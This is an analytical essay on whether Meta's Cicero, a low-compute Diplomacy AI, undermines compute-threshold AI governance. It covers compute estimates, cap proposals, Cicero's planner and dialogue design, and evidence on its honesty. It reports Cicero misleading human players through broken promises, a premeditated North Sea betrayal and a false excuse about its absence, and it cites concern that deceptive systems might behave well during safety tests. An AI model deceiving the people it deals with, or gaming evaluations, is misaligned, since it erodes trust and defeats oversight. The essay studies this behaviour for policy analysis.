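# Whether small specialized strategic systems undercut compute-threshold governance

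## Compute limits and the argument from Cicero

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws and proposals set thresholds above which a developer takes on extra duties or may not train the model at all. These thresholds rest on the observation that general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. Small specialized systems fit that pattern less well. Meta AI's Cicero, which reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, out-planned people and by some accounts deceived them, yet it took little compute to train by the standards of large models. Whether it undermines compute limits depends on the purpose of the limits and on exactly what Cicero did.

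### Training compute and how to estimate it

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total FLOP a job requires is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

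For language models, a rule of thumb gives a quick estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it takes as input. The factor of six comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to pass one token through the network (a multiplication and an addition) to the roughly four needed to work out how to adjust the parameters. So a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs roughly 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of a chip's top speed, so a single A100 would take about eleven days. A run of 10^25 FLOP is some 83,000 times larger.

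The rule works less well for self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, because much of the computation goes into generating the games. This matters for Cicero, whose planning component learned partly through self-play.

### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model is subject to requirements such as notification or testing, while a compute cap is the amount above which nobody may train a model. Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with both in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Developers using 10^21 FLOP or more would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits, and training above 10^24 FLOP would be banned.

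Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as an "initial filter". Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. A loose proxy is tolerable when crossing the threshold triggers a notification and a round of tests, since the tests can then clear the model. A cap on compute has no later stage at which the model could be cleared. Heim and Koessler hold that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, so their defence of thresholds does not extend to caps.

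The main reason for a cap is to prevent the development of general autonomous systems, which a tool-only regime forbids while allowing narrow or non-agentic AI. Aguirre (2025) proposes a version of this regime in *Keep the Future Human*, on the view that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Ideally a regulator would test for those properties directly, but a test needs a finished model, and by then the forbidden system may already exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that they would prefer to limit training by capability. They fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),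 which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

Compute can be estimated in advance, and its use leaves physical traces. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, and Aguirre points out that one firm manufactures the vast majority of them, using machines that only one other firm makes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, a developer who stayed within the hardware limit to avoid inspection would need about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

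The levels in force or under discussion lie far apart:

| Source | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | Safeguards and regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Miotti; Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation and other duties |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

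Aguirre's figure covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, while the others cover only training, so they are not quite comparable. Aguirre would also limit a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second.

Supporters of compute caps would combine them with other measures. Aguirre calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and would add strict legal liability for systems that are at once general, capable and autonomous. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training algorithms, since algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^24 in a little over two years.

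### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. All pieces are equally strong, so an army can normally dislodge another only with support from a neighbouring piece, which often belongs to another player. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Players therefore have to rely on each other's promises before they know whether those promises have been kept.

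Cicero combines a language model that writes the messages with a planning component that chooses the moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

### The argument and where it comes from

The case against compute limits runs as follows:

1. Cicero showed capable, deceptive strategic behaviour against people.
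2. Meta trained it with far less compute than any of the limits.
3. So such behaviour can arise below the limits.
4. Such behaviour is itself the danger that the limits target, or it grows into that danger.

Conclusion: limits on training compute fail at their purpose.

Step 3 follows from the two before it, since a single case is enough to prove that something is possible. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises, and no published author seems to defend all of them together. It combines material about Cicero from writers on AI deception with a conclusion from writers on compute policy, who mostly reach it for other reasons.

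The main source for the claim about deception is *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023). They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found, among other things, that it promised to protect England after agreeing with Germany to attack. They call the program "an expert liar". By contrast, The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* reported that it "always plays straight", and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that it won more than human players but was less deceptive and less persuasive. The argument can hold even if Cicero lies no more than people do, but only if its deception contributed to its winning. If Cicero won mainly by calculating moves well, then "capable" and "deceptive" in premise 1 describe two separate facts about it.

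The word "deceptive" raises a further difficulty. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they leave open whether the system has beliefs or goals of its own. This definition suits their purpose of describing behaviour, but it also covers Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding, and AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that sent troops on feints. Hardly anyone would say that Pluribus undercuts a treaty on superintelligence. If Cicero does, it must be because of something Pluribus lacks, and the obvious candidate is Cicero's ability to persuade people in ordinary language.

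Premise 2 is better supported but slightly overstated. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which was not large even at the time. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, an enormous amount of text for so small a model. It would need only about 62 billion tokens to reach 10^21 FLOP, which is an ordinary amount. Leaving self-play aside, Cicero therefore looks safely below every cap, but perhaps not below the level at which Miotti's duties begin.

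Park and colleagues again give the fullest argument for the step from deception to danger. They worry that a deceptive system might behave well during safety tests to get released, and they want regulators to treat any system capable of deception, including special-use systems, as high or unacceptable risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Cicero as evidence that deception can serve an AI system's goals and that current training methods can encourage it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Cicero under dangerous capabilities and argues that deception makes other capabilities more dangerous, since combined with strong planning it could allow manipulation over long periods. These arguments concern what deception could do in a more capable system, so they give some support to the "grows into" half of premise 4 but rather little to the "is itself" half.

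Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the point and adds two mechanisms. Developers can improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute by letting it compute for longer when it is used. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) to get comparable abilities with less training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using training compute alone as a threshold, partly because algorithms improve so fast.

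Regulators can respond to improving algorithms by lowering the compute limit from time to time, at least for a while, and Miotti's treaty provides for yearly reviews for that reason. But if the argument from Cicero is right, the limits were in the wrong place from the start for a whole class of dangers, and no tolerable adjustment would catch them. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism misjudges the purpose of thresholds, since a filter for general-purpose models need not catch everything. As far as thresholds go, that reply also works against the argument from Cicero.

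### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The claim that limits on training compute fail at their purpose has a weak version, that limits miss some harmful narrow systems, and a strong version, that they do not block dangerous agency. Dangerous agency here means the ability to pursue goals autonomously across many domains well enough to cause severe harm or resist correction.

Supporters of compute thresholds concede most of the weak conclusion. Heim and Koessler write that certain low-compute models could present significant risks, and they leave those partly to other kinds of regulation. They also doubt that separate thresholds for specialized models would always help. Such a threshold makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more risk within the domain and the threshold does not cover too many developers. Specialized biological tools, for instance, generally need about a hundredth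 of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a large number of laboratories.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) offers the best worked-out case for something like the weak conclusion, although it concerns small general-purpose models, not game players. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. A cluster of ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip available second-hand, would be enough for even the upper estimates. Tightening the limits would not solve the problem, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation engines takes more compute than the campaigns do. But Puri's estimates cover only running a model, and a model that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to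 train. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of text takes more than 10^24 FLOP, so a strict cap would have stopped some of the models that fall under a looser threshold.

Cicero gives the weak conclusion only limited support. It is a narrow system below the caps, but the people it misled lost nothing more than a board game. To use it as evidence that limits miss *harmful* systems, one would have to show that a similar program built for business or political negotiations would work there and do damage. Park and colleagues imagine successors to Cicero that advise politicians and executives. That forecast is reasonable to worry about, but the original system is not evidence that it will come true.

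The strong conclusion needs a stronger reading of premise 4, that Cicero's behaviour is itself what the limits target. That reading does not fit the cap proposals, which were not meant to stop a program that can only play Diplomacy, however well it lies. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, by which they mean an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they explicitly allow application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. Aguirre reserves the strictest treatment for systems that are general as well as capable and autonomous. Aguirre would also forbid "deliberately deceptive" AI, but under a separate prohibition that does not depend on the cap.

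The remaining claim is that behaviour like Cicero's grows into the danger. This could happen if skill at Diplomacy carried over to other tasks, or if developers could build broadly capable agents without large training runs by joining modest language models to good planning components. The second possibility would be serious by the cap supporters' own standards, since Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive a new way of building AI that needed far less computation. Cicero would then matter as an early sign of such a method, and much less for whether it deceived other players.

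## How Cicero plays Diplomacy

Cicero's planner chooses which moves to make and which to ask of other players, and its language model puts those choices into English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, calls the link between the two an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The argument against compute limits depends partly on how much the planner and the language model each contribute to Cicero's wins.

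### The parts

Cicero contains several neural networks, which Meta trained separately, and a search procedure that runs during play. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe them all. These do most of the work:

| Part | Design | Training material | Reads the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | 2.7 billion parameters | Internet text, then messages from human games | Yes |
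| Move-prediction models | BART-large, a smaller language model | Human games | Yes |
| Nonsense classifiers | 16 models, also BART-large | Real messages and faulty ones | Most do |
| Policy and value network | 10 blocks, 224 channels | Human games, then self-play | No |

To build the dialogue model, Meta started with a language model trained on internet text, then trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 webDiplomacy games to predict what a person would write next. The move-prediction models learned to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation.

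The policy and value network takes the board and the recent orders as input, but no dialogue. It outputs a probability for each set of orders the players might submit (the policy) and an estimate of each player's final score (the value). Its blocks are successive stages of processing, and its channels are the 224 numbers that represent each region of the map at each stage.

Only this last network was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a score. The dialogue model never received a reward for winning a game or for talking another player into a move. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the practice games had no dialogue. The trained network does affect what Cicero writes, since the planner uses it to choose intents and to reject messages that would hurt Cicero's position. But any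 persuasive habits in the prose come from the people whose messages the dialogue model imitates.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose Cicero is playing England early in a game and has an army in Edinburgh that a fleet can carry to Norway or Belgium. Both are supply centres, the regions that count towards victory. A player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright.

Cicero first uses a move-prediction model to assign probabilities to the orders each player might give, based on the board and Cicero's conversations. This forecast is the anchor policy, a model of how people usually play in such a position after such a conversation. There are far too many possible combinations of orders to examine, so Cicero keeps 35 sets of orders per player. It draws some of the candidates from the policy network, which can produce strong moves that people seldom play.

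The forecast alone would be easy to exploit. Brown and colleagues tested an imitation model on a similar English position, and it predicted with about 94 per cent probability that England would ship the army to Norway. They then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium. England had agreed to nothing, but the model now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. In human games such thanks tend to follow a real agreement, so the model had apparently learned to treat them as proof of one. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a player could get a purely imitative program to leave Paris by saying they were glad it had agreed to leave.

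Planning corrects for this. Cicero pairs itself with each of the other six players separately, because conversations are private and France can't react to what England told Germany. For each pair, it runs 256 rounds of simulated play. In each round, the planner draws a set of orders for Cicero and for the other player, and the policy network fills in likely orders for the remaining five. The game's rules determine the resulting position, and the value network scores it. Orders that score well gain probability in later rounds, but the anchor policy limits this increase for orders people would rarely play. Cicero then combines its six forecasts and picks the orders that do best against them. The simulation stops at the next round of negotiation or movement, so the value network has to estimate how the rest of the game will go.

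The chosen orders become Cicero's half of the intent, which favours honest messages. For the recipient's half, the planner considers only plausible orders, meaning those at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely orders, both in the planner's forecast and in a model of what people tend to discuss at that point. It then picks the plausible orders with the highest expected score for Cicero.

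To show what difference an intent makes, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model three different ones for England in the same position:

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without provoking Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for the same support and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
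| Land in Norway and move to the Barents Sea, against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether an army in Norway would be a problem |
| Land in Norway and support France into Belgium, to keep Germany out | Offers the support | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether an army in Norway would be a problem |

Cicero's messages follow its plans only loosely. For example, Russia gets the same question, word for word, whether or not an English fleet is heading toward it.

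To learn to follow intents, the dialogue model needed training messages labelled with intents, which people's messages don't have. Meta therefore used a move-prediction model to label each message with the orders it implied. The orders that players actually submitted would have been poor labels, because people lie and change their minds. Before training the labelling model, the developers removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive. When they used it, they added invented lines of agreement to the end of each conversation so that it would predict orders as if both sides meant what they had said. On 194 messages that the developers labelled by hand, its labels matched the content 97 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

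Once Cicero has an intent, the dialogue model writes candidate messages and Cicero filters them. The 16 nonsense classifiers learned to tell real messages from ones with planted faults, such as the wrong country's name or a passage that a weaker model had filled in. Cicero discards a message if any one classifier scores it as likely enough to be nonsense. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53 per cent of candidates.

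Another filter checks whether a message would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely, which suggests that the message contradicts the plan. In a test with only 20 such contradictions, it caught 65 per cent of them but also rejected 24 per cent of the other messages. A further filter estimates how each of eight candidate messages would affect Cicero's expected score by rerunning the planner as though the recipient had read it. If the effects differ enough, the filter drops the worst three messages. This makes Cicero less likely to tell an enemy where it is about to attack. Simpler rules block insults, repetition and talk of things the model has no information about, such as time zones.

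Errors still get through. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy about moving an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

Cicero plans again after every message it sends or receives. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the English fleet will withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes at Edinburgh. If England agrees only if France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because the full bargain would leave it too exposed. When time runs out, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan.

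Cicero in effect checks whether the other player would gain by doing something other than what the conversation suggests, rather than classifying incoming messages as true or false. It also relates dialogue only to the current turn's moves, so it can't plan to build a player's trust now and use it three turns later.

### What the planner maximizes

The planning algorithm, called piKL, assumes that players want a high score but also tend to play as people usually do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for Diplomacy without dialogue. Each player i maximizes

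U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is player i's policy, which gives a probability for each set of orders, and π_−i is the policies of all the other players. u_i is player i's expected score if everyone follows those policies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_i is from the anchor policy, τ_i. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π_i puts more probability on orders that are unlikely under τ_i. λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence.

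If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a) / λ)

where Q_i(a) is the expected score from playing a. Suppose the anchor policy gives 90 per cent to one set of orders and 10 per cent to another, and the second would raise the player's expected score by 0.02. (An outright win counts as 1, and the average score is one seventh.) With a large λ of 0.3, the second option rises only to about 11 per cent, so the planner expects the player to do the usual thing. With λ at 0.01 it rises to 45 per cent. With λ at 0.001 it is practically certain, and the planner is treating the player as a pure calculator.

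People differ in how closely they follow convention, so in its forecasts Cicero draws λ at random for each player in each round from six values ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. It scales these values up in positions where the outcome is especially uncertain. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this refinement in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They interpret each value as a type of player, with each player's type hidden from the others.

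Cicero uses a small λ of 0.003 when choosing its own orders, so the conversation does little more than break ties. In the example above, Cicero would choose the less expected orders as soon as they were worth 0.0066 more than the expected ones (0.003 times the natural logarithm of 9). A promise can make the promised orders more likely under the anchor policy, but Cicero will still choose other orders if they are worth slightly more.

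Jacob and colleagues measured the effect of λ in games without dialogue. With λ at 0.1, their program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Setting λ to 0.001, which pushed the program only mildly toward human play, raised its score about 5 per cent above that of a search with no anchor policy and also improved its predictions of human moves.

### Why self-play alone fails

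Chess and Go programs became superhuman through self-play without needing to play like people. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because a player's success depends on whether others cooperate, and there are many ways to cooperate. For example, an order to support an attack works only if it names the exact attack the ally makes. Copies of one program can settle on any convention about who attacks and who supports, but a human ally won't know it. Language makes the problem worse, because nothing would lead programs that learned to communicate only with each other to use English.

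*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in Diplomacy without messages. Its program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games. In the seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3 per cent. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games, scored 11 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORA had learned to play very well with partners who shared its conventions, but even DORAs from separate training runs scored only 3 to 8 per cent when they played each other.

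The result was similar in a tournament with people. In a 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games without messages, involving 62 people and several programs. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, DORA came 32nd, with an average score of 13 per cent. A version of Diplodocus, which also trained by self-play but used an anchor policy to stay close to human play, came first. It averaged 27 per cent, though the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

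Cicero's policy and value network learned by a similar method. One change was to use a single anchor policy for all seven players jointly, so that the network could learn how allies coordinate their moves even though it never receives their messages. Cicero's skill with human partners therefore depends on a large record of human play (125,261 games). This is a practical obstacle to building a similar system for business or politics, where no such record of complete games with known scores exists.

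### How well Cicero plays, and why

Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Meta didn't tell them that a program was in their game. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, by Meta AI's count. If nobody won a game outright, the players split the points in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre totals. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games.

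These results support the claim of "human-level" play, but they don't show that Cicero could beat the best human players. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero by keeping opponents from noticing its mistakes, and they expect slower games with more detailed negotiation to be harder for it.

Intents clearly improved the messages. Two expert players, both co-authors of the Cicero paper, rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the dialogue model had written them. The ratings came before any filtering:

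| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Knowing the board did most to stop the model from writing about impossible situations. Adding the intent mainly helped it stick to the plan, with 12 more of the 126 messages passing that test. Better messages needn't win more games, however, and for that question Brown and colleagues relied on simulations. They put one program among six copies of another and played 280 games for each pairing. The "imitation agent" in these games copies human moves and messages without planning:

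| Single program | Average score against six imitation agents | Average score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense classifiers | 35.8% | not tested |
| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
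| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The benefit of planning is plain. Cicero scored 32 per cent against six imitation agents, while an imitation agent managed only 4.5 per cent against six Ciceros. Replacing the value function from reinforcement learning with one that learned only from human games cut Cicero's score to 25.8 per cent. (That this equals its league average is a coincidence.)

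The figures on dialogue are harder to interpret. Against imitation agents, Cicero lost more than half its score when it could not send messages, but removing the intents and filters, which had improved the messages, did not lower the score. Brown and colleagues found that the score depended almost entirely on how many messages Cicero sent. In human games, frequent friendly messages go together with friendly moves, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to the quantity. Against other copies of Cicero, quadrupling the messages raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The simulations therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the planner but very little about how much Cicero's words matter to a human opponent.

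*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested the value of communication in another way, with 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent Cicero's normal messages, some sent only messages about game actions, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained players just 0.2 of a supply centre over random ones, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centres. But all the players were copies of Cicero, on which talk has little effect.

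Games with people give somewhat better evidence. For the league games, Brown and colleagues worked out which orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. Those orders would have produced about 2.1 successfully coordinated support moves per game between Cicero and other players. The orders it chose after negotiating produced 2.6, so negotiation added roughly one coordinated move every two games. Human players still cooperated more effectively, averaging 3.5.

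*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 later games with people, but copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. The results by country are more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres to the humans' 1.0, but as Italy it averaged 4.1 to their 3.9. The study attributes Cicero's advantage to strategy, and the other evidence supports that explanation. However, none of these experiments put a silent Cicero among people who were free to negotiate with one another, which would be the most direct way to measure what its messages contribute.

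## Whether Cicero deceives

Meta said that Cicero was mostly honest, while Park and colleagues read the transcripts of its games and called it an expert liar. They were partly applying different standards. Meta looked at whether Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, while Park and colleagues also looked at whether it later kept its promises.

### Four kinds of deception

Park and colleagues define deception by behaviour alone, as a regular pattern of causing false beliefs, and they don't count accidental falsehoods. They suggest asking whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human.

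Lying is narrower than deception, since a liar says something they know to be false in order to mislead the listener. It is hard to say what Cicero knows, but it always has a current plan, so the closest it could come to lying is sending a message that contradicts its plan at the time.

A broken commitment is a stated promise to make a move, followed by a different move. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* takes the idea from Kramár and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, and puts it as a formula. If a is an order that a player has promised and A is the set of orders the player finally submits, then

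broken commitment = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

Anyone with the messages and the orders can check this without knowing what the player was thinking. But it also counts honest changes of plan, and it misses deception that involves no promise.

Planned deception means choosing a misleading message because of what the listener will do on believing it. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* draws a similar line between agents that learn to deceive by trial and error and agents that target the way others draw inferences. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, give formulas that make the idea more exact for Diplomacy. Suppose player j asks player i to make the moves â_i and promises to make the moves â_j in return, but really plans a_j. Without the request, i would have played a_i. The deceiver's gain and the victim's loss are then

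edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

where u is a player's expected score. In one of their examples, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia while planning to attack Italian-held Trieste. Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's help, and the betrayal costs Italy 0.102. (An outright win is worth 1.) A player who makes a false promise because the edge is positive is practising planned deception.

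Pluribus's bluffs and AlphaStar's feints are behavioural deception. They are not lies or broken commitments, because a player who bets or moves troops is not stating or promising anything. They need not be planned deception either, because a program can learn from wins and losses alone that they work, without estimating what its opponents believe.

Cicero writes to people in English, so it could in principle deceive in all four ways.

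### Meta's case for honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They say this mainly because Cicero's messages start from the orders it currently plans to submit. They accept that this has drawbacks. Cicero may reveal an attack to its victim, and the dialogue model sometimes has to state a hostile plan openly, which it saw few examples of in training because people rarely do so.

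Those examples came from people who lied fairly often. In 12 human games whose players labelled their own messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues count 842 lies among 17,289 messages, or about 5 per cent. To find the most deceptive 5 per cent of turns, which they removed, Cicero's developers gave each turn in their data a "lie score". They took a dialogue model and estimated how likely it was that some player would begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn":

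lie score = max over players i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j)

The sum runs over a list of accusations m, and each probability depends on the turn's conversation and the resulting position. A betrayal could go undetected if the victim would be unlikely to complain about it.

Park and colleagues describe Cicero as trained on a truthful subset of the data, which is easy to misread. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in their supplement that this subset was used to train the model that labels each message with the orders it implies. The dialogue model was trained on nearly all of the 12.9 million messages, including lies.

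The labels keep those lies from doing much harm. If a player in the training data offered support into Belgium and then attacked, the labelling model still labels the offer with an order to support. The dialogue model therefore learns which words go with that order, whether or not the player meant them. During play, Cicero supplies the orders it plans to carry out, so the resulting message should be true. Cicero's honesty thus depends much more on how accurate the labels are and how closely the dialogue model follows them than on how many liars the developers removed.

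Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, says in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that even telling a player that it was attacking them did no harm. According to Goff, Cicero learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Vice makes the stronger claim that Cicero's designers removed its ability to lie.

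That claim is too strong even on Meta's own figures. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and their supplement allows a rough estimate of how often. In five test games with an early version, experts found 20 such messages among 1,013. At the error rates Meta measured, its contradiction filter would leave 7 of them among some 760 messages, or about one in 110. Cicero sent around 130 messages per game, so typically one would have been false when sent. The estimate rests on only 20 cases, and the final version may have done better.

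### The examples from the transcripts

Park and colleagues consider a commitment honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They found that Cicero failed on both counts.

The main example in Park and colleagues' paper comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they agreed on an invasion. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and remarked that England believed it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

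In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

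In the last example, which doesn't involve moves, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues looked for deception and found what they call numerous cases, but they did not count the promises that Cicero kept.

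In a statement to Agence France-Presse (Taipei Times, 2024), Meta did not dispute the deceptions. It said that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. These points bear on how much the deception matters, but they do not defend Meta's earlier claim about Cicero's honesty.

Park told Courthouse News that the claim had looked suspicious from the start, because well-timed betrayals give a player an advantage and Cicero had done very well. Park's general explanation is that AI systems deceive when deception is the best way to succeed at their training task. This fits Pluribus and AlphaStar better than it fits Cicero, whose dialogue model was never rewarded for winning. Cicero's misleading messages must have had another cause.

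### How Cicero misleads people without planning to lie

Cicero breaks some promises because it plans again after every message. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". That is consistent with Cicero making a sincere promise and then changing its plan, but making the promise can itself cause the change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacking England would raise Cicero's expected score by 0.04 if England leaves its coast undefended and lower it by 0.02 if England defends. While relations are tense, the planner estimates a 70 per cent chance that England will defend. The attack is then worth 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.7 × 0.02 = −0.002, so Cicero plans to keep the peace and sincerely offers a truce. England accepts. People who accept a truce tend to relax their defences, so the planner lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, and the attack is now worth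 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.028.

The truce also makes peaceful moves by Cicero more likely under the anchor policy, the model of how people usually play, but this restrains Cicero very little. Even if the anchor policy gives the peaceful orders 99 per cent and the attack 1 per cent, the attack needs to be worth only about 0.014 more (0.003 × ln 99) for Cicero to prefer it. Cicero attacks, although every message it sent matched its plan at the time.

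A person in this position would worry about losing England's trust. Cicero mostly doesn't account for that risk, because it relates dialogue only to the current turn's moves. Nothing in the published design warns England when the plan changes. Friendly talk doesn't always end this way. In a truce that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero pulled back its fleet as agreed.

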